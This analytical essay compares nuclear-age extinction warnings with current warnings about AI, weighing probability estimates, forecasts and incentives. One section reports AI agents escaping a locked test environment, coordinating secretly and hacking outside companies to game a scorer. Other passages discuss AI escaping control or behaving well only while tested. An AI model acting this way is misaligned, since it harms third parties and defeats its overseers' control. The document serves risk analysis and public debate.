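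Wohlstetter's complaint about scientists in politics fits Szilard better than almost anyone. According to Bernstein, when Szilard gave his speech at Harvard in November 1961, he called the chances of avoiding war over the next two years "slim", whereas the printed text says ten years. If "slim" means a one in ten chance of avoiding war, the risk of war would be about 68 per cent a year, which is hard to justify on any evidence he had. The war he thought probable did not happen, but the Cuban missile crisis fell within those two years, so he was right that the danger was about to become acute.

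Leo Szilard's fear of nuclear war was sincere. He fled to Geneva during the Cuban missile crisis, and the following year he told a friend that he would consider himself "not a hero but a fool" on his deathbed if he stayed in Washington until the bombs fell.

Bernstein concludes that Szilard may have contributed slightly to the thaw in the Cold War, but that neither he nor the *Bulletin* could overcome the larger forces behind the conflict. Still, the superpowers later adopted some of the ideas Szilard had promoted. He discussed a telephone link between Washington and Moscow with Khrushchev in October 1960, and the two governments set up a direct line in 1963, using teleprinters instead of telephones. He warned that missile defences would drive each side to build more missiles, and in 1972 the superpowers signed a treaty limiting such defences. Other people had also proposed both measures,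 so it is impossible to say how much credit he deserves.

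## What the case can and cannot show about fears of extinction from AI

Some of the people who build artificial intelligence (AI) now warn that it could cause human extinction, and both they and their critics cite the nuclear age to support their views. Critics argue that people should discount these warnings because experts predicted doom before and were wrong. Supporters of the warnings answer that humanity was lucky in the Cold War and that the earlier warnings helped, so people should take the new ones seriously.

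### Two lessons from the same history

James Lewis, a technology specialist at CSIS, a Washington research institute, made the critics' case in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*. He called the fear of AI the latest in "a series of panics" that had all proved wrong. His examples included a magazine's 1964 announcement of an age of famine and a 2019 prediction that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions. The pandemic prediction is a poor example because Lewis put deaths from Covid-19 at 7 million, roughly the total governments reported, while the World Health Organization estimated almost 15 million extra deaths in the first two years alone.

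Lewis thinks nuclear weapons are the only technology that has ever posed a real existential threat, so he does not count nuclear war among the false alarms. He thinks people learned from nuclear weapons to imagine the later, groundless threats. Mueller and Pinker do include the nuclear prophecies in their lists of failed predictions.

Beard and Bronson partly credit the scientists for the long peace and want people to take other global risks as seriously. Toby Ord treats the Cold War as a narrow escape. In *The Precipice* he put the risk from AI over the next hundred years at 1 in 10, a hundred times his figure for nuclear war.

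The nuclear warnings are a reason to discount the AI ones only if the nuclear scientists predicted extinction, were wrong through bad judgement and not just because the world got lucky, and made a mistake that AI researchers are also prone to. Most of the scientists said only that extinction was possible. Those who went further went wrong in different ways, so a critic has to say which of these mistakes AI researchers are making. Snow, for example, misjudged how governments would behave, while Kurchatov and his colleagues greatly overestimated the reach of fallout.

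People who think luck and warnings saved humanity must also show that the danger was high, that the warnings reduced it, and that similar warnings can reduce the danger from AI. The danger of war may well have been high, but the danger of extinction probably was not. The warnings helped end nuclear tests in the atmosphere, but nobody knows whether they prevented a war.

Both sides rely heavily on the fact that no nuclear war happened. But that fact cannot show whether a war would have killed everyone. Scientists had to judge that from physics and climate models. With AI, too, evidence about the steps that could lead to extinction is likely to be more useful than the track record of past predictions of extinction.

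### What the present warnings claim

In May 2023 hundreds of AI scientists and the heads of the leading American AI companies signed a one-sentence statement, which The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* quoted in full. It began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranked that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories gave no probability, date or mechanism, so people who put the risk at 1 in 1,000 and people who put it at 1 in 2 could both have signed.

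The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of 28 July 2026 was milder. In it, employees of the main AI companies asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if that ever became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The letter opens by saying that AI could bring a much better future but "that outcome is not guaranteed". thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduced the text the next day and gave a count of 1,224 signatures, and Willison (2026) counted 1,324 a few days later. An AFP report in Prothom Alo, *Doomsday tech*, described the signatories as calling for support for a coordinated slowdown, which is a stronger request than the one they made. Newspapers had similarly overstated Arnold's estimate in 1950.

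In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown in AI development. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026). AI was speeding up its own development, and in July a large group of AI agents (programs that carry out computer tasks by themselves) had broken into another company's systems without being asked to. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over "the entire internet" and do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage. That would be a disaster, but one far short of extinction. Unlike most warnings, his has a time limit, which ends in September 2027.

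Later that month 22 researchers published a paper on what would happen if AI took over the work of improving AI. They included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. The paper's summary warned that systems far more capable than people might permanently escape human control and "act to marginalize humanity" (Chan, Winter, Barto and colleagues, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, 2026). The full paper said that in the most extreme case the loss of control could lead to extinction, according to a Hungarian news report (Qubit, *Kezelhetetlen intelligenciarobbanásra figyelmeztetnek a világ vezető AI-kutatói*, 2026).

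The strongest statements came from individuals. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the risk at more than 10 per cent over the next decade. He was responding to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the company and accused it of gambling with people's lives.

| Warning | What could happen | How likely |
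|---|---|---|
| One-sentence statement, May 2023 | Extinction | Not stated |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | AI research automates itself, with effects that are hard to predict | Companies believe they "could be close" |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Agents take over the internet | "Could" happen within 6 to 12 months |
| Chan and colleagues, September 2026 | Loss of control and, at the extreme, extinction | Uncertain |
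| Hubinger, September 2026 | Extinction | More than 10% in a decade |

As in the 1950s, the more carefully worded documents say that something is possible, and only individuals say how likely it is.

### Sceptics and forecasters

Hussein Abbass, a computing professor in Canberra, told AFP that percentages like Hubinger's were "absolutely unscientific" and that people could still control the situation, though he also wanted governments to regulate AI. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has dismissed the fear of extinction for years. He argues that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, and that engineers can build limits into a system's goals.

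The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that governments should not base policy on percentage estimates of the risk of extinction from AI. They reasoned that a forecaster can get a probability from how often something has happened before, from a tested theory, or from personal judgement. No species has ever lost control of an AI, and there is no theory from which to calculate the risk, so only judgement is left. Their argument applies equally to low estimates. It also counts against using the nuclear scientists as a track record, because one dissimilar case cannot show how often such warnings prove right.

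The published estimates range from less than 1 per cent to near certainty. Some of the difference comes from what each of them covers.

| Who | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, a decision theorist | "Roughly certain" | Everyone dies, if someone builds a powerful AI with current techniques |
| Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI | 10–20% | An AI takeover in which many or most people die |
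| AI researchers in a survey (median) | 5–10% | Extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power |
| AI experts in a forecasting tournament (median) | 3% | Extinction by 2100 |
| Two self-described optimists | About 1% | A catastrophic AI takeover |
| Superforecasters in the same tournament (median) | 0.38% | Extinction by 2100 |

AI Impacts collected four of these figures in 2023 and described Christiano's as the risk of extinction, although a takeover that killed most people would leave survivors. The survey question also combined extinction with outcomes in which people survive but lose power. Only the two tournament figures are directly comparable. The Economist reported that superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting contests, were much less worried than the specialists.

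Participants in the tournament, held in 2022, also estimated the chance of human extinction from nuclear war by 2100. The median estimate was 0.074 per cent among superforecasters and 0.55 per cent among specialists. Although the two groups' estimates differed by a factor of about eight, both groups thought extinction from AI was about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear war.

Nobody can score these forecasts yet, but some shorter-term questions from the same tournament have answers. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. This suggests that both groups, especially the superforecasters, underestimated how fast AI would improve. It is much weaker evidence that they underestimated the risk of extinction, because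 a machine that is good at mathematics may still do what people tell it.

### From a capable machine to the last survivor

For nuclear war, the risk of extinction was the chance of a war multiplied by the chance that a war would kill everyone. For a loss of control over AI there are at least three factors:

P(extinction) = P(someone builds superhuman AI) × P(it escapes control, if built) × P(everyone dies, if it escapes).

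If the first factor is 80 per cent over the next decade and the second is 50 per cent, the third, the chance that an escaped AI would kill everyone, must be at least 25 per cent to reach Hubinger's 10 per cent. Someone who accepts the first two figures but puts the third at 1 per cent gets a risk of 0.4 per cent.

The nuclear case can help with the last factor. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told AFP that a future AI might spread new diseases or start a nuclear war by hacking into early warning systems. If an AI relied on nuclear war alone, the evidence on fallout and smoke would still apply, because the AI might make war more likely but would not make the bombs deadlier.

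Other routes are harder to rule out. Unlike the fallout and cold after a nuclear war, which would largely spare some places, an AI trying to kill everyone could search for survivors. But Vermeer, who led the RAND study of extinction, pointed out that it would need to control physical equipment, get people to help it without their discovering its purpose, and keep running after they were gone. Each of these requirements would give people a chance to stop it.

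Russell stressed that fears of extinction are not about present systems, and said that for the next year or two he was more worried about people misusing AI. He also argued that people should not expect to foresee how a more intelligent system would kill them, any more than chimpanzees could say how humans would wipe them out. Like Bridgman's argument of 1946, this argument is a good reason not to put the risk at zero, but it does not help anyone choose between an estimate of 0.1 per cent and one of 10 per cent.

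### Can anyone calculate it?

In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark urged AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people would lose control of a superhuman AI. He named it after Compton's supposed limit for the risk of igniting the atmosphere, although the physicists had calculated a balance between energy produced and energy lost, not a probability.

Part of the argument about AI has a similar form. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as years of AI progress compressed into months or less. It could happen if AI systems did the research that improves AI, because companies can copy them and run millions at once, and each improvement would make the researchers better. Working against this, new ideas get harder to find. Economists often describe the balance with a number, *r*, which is how many times the software doubles in efficiency for each doubling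 of all the research ever done on it. If AI does all the research and the amount of computing hardware stays fixed,

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1).

If *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. After ten doublings, for example, the next takes about a third as long as the first if *r* is 1.2, and nearly six times as long if *r* is 0.8. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1.

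Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could assume the worst about nitrogen because the size of a nucleus limits how reactive it can be. Nobody knows a comparable upper limit for *r*, which also leaves out some things that might stop the process. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report, the paper acknowledges that shortages of hardware and work that is hard to automate could also prevent an explosion. Qubit cites modelling in which progress becomes ten times faster within a year and a half of full automation.

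Even if that model is right, it only predicts faster progress. Nobody has an equation that predicts whether a system will obey people, or what it would do if it did not. AI Impacts notes that researchers have no agreed method for calculating the risk of extinction and no experience with anything more intelligent than people. Fear of AI therefore has less scientific support than the fear of fallout had in 1955, when outsiders could check it with a rough calculation from published figures.

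### What insiders know, and who has to decide

In the 1950s governments kept both reassuring and alarming information secret, including Bethe's memorandum on strontium-90 and the Strath Report on what ten bombs could do to Britain. Experts with access to secrets still disagreed, and Kurchatov feared fallout far more than Bethe did.

With AI, companies hold most of the secrets. Anthropic reported that by August 2026 its systems were completing 26 per cent of its internal research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. Outsiders cannot easily check this, and Anthropic (September 2026) noted in a post on measuring the pace of AI development that it had used its own models to make the ratings. Chan and colleagues want governments to require such figures and to place auditors inside the companies, much as the American nuclear regulator keeps inspectors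 at power stations. Amodei has made a similar commitment for Anthropic. If this works, the public will depend less on the word of the companies' employees.

Many insiders are worried about AI, which is a reason to listen to them, but their worry is weaker evidence than it looks because people who already believe AI is dangerous are more likely to take jobs in AI safety. A survey of safety researchers would therefore find a lot of worry even if they had learned nothing about the danger from their work.

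Deterrence is also much less relevant to AI. A nuclear war could start only if somebody fired a weapon, even by mistake, and fear of retaliation or the taboo against using nuclear weapons could hold that person back. An AI system that escaped control might do harm that nobody had ordered, and its makers could not count on threats to stop it.

But building such a system takes many decisions over months or years, and people could stop at any point. Competition makes stopping difficult. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a game in which each player does better by pressing on, whatever the others do, although all of them would be better off if everyone held back. The nuclear powers faced a similar problem with testing, and in 1963 they solved part of it. It helped that nuclear explosions in the atmosphere are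 easy to detect from abroad, whereas a company's training run is much harder to detect.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents were trying to raise their scores on a test of hacking skills. In August METR, which evaluates AI systems, published "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration". METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying to work out how the test's scorer worked more than to steal the answers.

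The break-in is some evidence that a system could escape control, the second factor in the calculation above. Agents went beyond their task, cooperated on a large scale and attacked outsiders without being ordered to. But METR's findings do not show that the agents wanted to hurt people, and people did regain control of them. The break-in therefore provides almost no evidence about the third factor, the chance that an escaped AI would kill everyone.

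Amodei acknowledged that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he argued that a group of agents with the same faults and greater abilities could have caused a catastrophe. The Bravo test is a reason to take this argument seriously, because it showed how little the fallout from the first bombs had revealed about the fallout from large ones.

The comparison with Bravo is less helpful for predicting how much worse things could get. Physicists knew that more fission would make more fallout, so they could estimate the effect of a bomb ten times as large. No such rule connects an agent's abilities to the damage it would do. More capable agents might find more ways round their limits, or they might better understand what people want from them. Companies might also fix the fault. The New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI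 Safety Laws* (2026) calls recent incidents "a warning shot to us all", and this one did give people time to react, whereas a large nuclear war would have given them very little.

### Who gains from alarm or reassurance

Anthropic and OpenAI both expect to sell shares to the public soon, and some sceptics told AFP that frightening warnings make their products look powerful and worth investing in. Others complained that talk of extinction distracts people from job losses and discrimination. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* describes reactions to Amodei's essay ranging from "a marketing ploy" to a complaint that slowing down is nowhere near enough.

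The same article compares the dispute to Oppenheimer's with Truman, because in both cases the people building the technology feared it and the governments did not. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and a Chinese state newspaper called Amodei's proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance. But Oppenheimer was a government adviser with no ownership stake in the bomb, whereas Amodei runs a company that profits from AI. That gives Amodei a stronger motive to exaggerate AI's power, but it also lets him slow part of the work himself.

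Commercial interest can also favour reassurance, because alarm invites regulation and delays cost money. A warning is easier to believe when the speaker gives something up to make it. Coxon left Anthropic before his shares had vested, according to an NDTV report of September 2026, so a higher share price is unlikely to have been his motive. A speaker's motives are a reason to check a claim, but they don't determine whether it is true. In the 1950s Teller wanted to keep testing bombs, and he was still roughly right about how small a danger test fallout posed to any one person.

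### The same questions for two claims

The Russell–Einstein Manifesto and the paper by Chan and colleagues can reasonably be compared, because both are fairly careful and had eminent signatories.

| Question | Manifesto, 1955 | Chan and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What is the claim? | War with many hydrogen bombs "might possibly" end the human race | An intelligence explosion could lead to loss of control and, at the extreme, extinction |
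| Possible, conditional or likely? | Possible, if war comes | Possible, if the explosion comes |
| What evidence would lower the risk? | Measurements showing that fallout is too thin or too uneven to kill everyone | Signs that research speeds up little, or that control improves as systems get more capable |
| What does the best critic say? | Many people would survive, even in the countries attacked (Kahn) | Nobody has a sound basis for a probability (Narayanan and Kapoor) |
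| What would acting on it cost if it is false? | Little for a test ban, possibly a great deal for one-sided disarmament | Little for auditors, possibly many lives for a long delay |

Most of the evidence that could lower estimates of the risk the manifesto described arrived within about ten years, as scientists measured the strontium-90 in people's bones. With AI, such evidence is harder to interpret. A system that behaves well in a test may be safe, or it may have recognised that it was being tested. Years of ordinary use, monitored by independent evaluators, would be better evidence, but a company that releases a more capable system every few months never has that much experience with its latest one.

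The critics' replies also differ in strength. Kahn offered his own estimate, with numbers that others could dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that anyone can give a useful number. Their argument weakens Hubinger's estimate of 10 per cent but does not show that the risk is small.

Acting on a false alarm sometimes does little harm. In 1974 a committee of biologists led by Paul Berg asked their colleagues to stop some experiments that combined the DNA of different organisms, in case they created a dangerous germ. The biologists complied, agreed on safety rules the following year and relaxed many of them later. AI Impacts quotes Berg as saying in 2007 that they had "overestimated the risks", but that caution was sensible because they had no data at the time.

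Slowing AI could cost much more. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and writes that his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, with an invented figure, that advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths. A year's delay would then cost about 6 million lives. Counting only the 8.3 billion people now alive, it would be worth that price if it cut the risk of extinction by more than

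6 million ÷ 8.3 billion ≈ 0.07 percentage points.

To be worthwhile, the delay would have to remove less than a hundredth of the risk if Hubinger's estimate is right, or about a fifth if the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent is right. This calculation leaves out lost income, future generations and the chance that a less careful country would take the lead. It also assumes that people would use the year well, which Amodei thinks they could.

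In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster, because the risk depends on how people build it. This view is reasonable, but it makes warnings harder to judge later. If companies slow down and nothing terrible happens, he can say that slowing down worked, as Snow's defenders could say of the test ban.

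### How much can one case establish?

Suppose somebody thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that a new technology will cause extinction. They expect experts to sound the alarm in nine out of ten cases where such a danger is real, and in three out of ten where it is not. When experts do sound the alarm, the estimate should rise to

(0.02 × 0.9) ÷ (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.3) ≈ 5.8 per cent.

Now they learn that the nuclear scientists raised a false alarm. If their figure of three in ten carried as much weight as ten past cases, the figure rises to four in eleven, and the estimate falls from 5.8 to 4.8 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show that one more false alarm should not change anyone's mind much. Three more would lower the estimate to 3.8 per cent.

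The scientists underestimated some nuclear dangers and overestimated others, so calling their warnings a single false alarm is a simplification. Survivors can also list only false alarms and dangers that humanity avoided, because nobody would be left to record an extinction.

AI Impacts looked for cases in which scientists had considered whether their own research might end the world, and found only five. One was AI itself, and another, whether to send messages to possible civilisations in space, is still unsettled. The other three were the ignition of the atmosphere, Berg's DNA experiments and a particle collider. Physicists could calculate that the danger was negligible for the atmosphere and the collider before they went ahead, but Berg's committee could not do the same for its experiments, and AI researchers cannot do so for AI.
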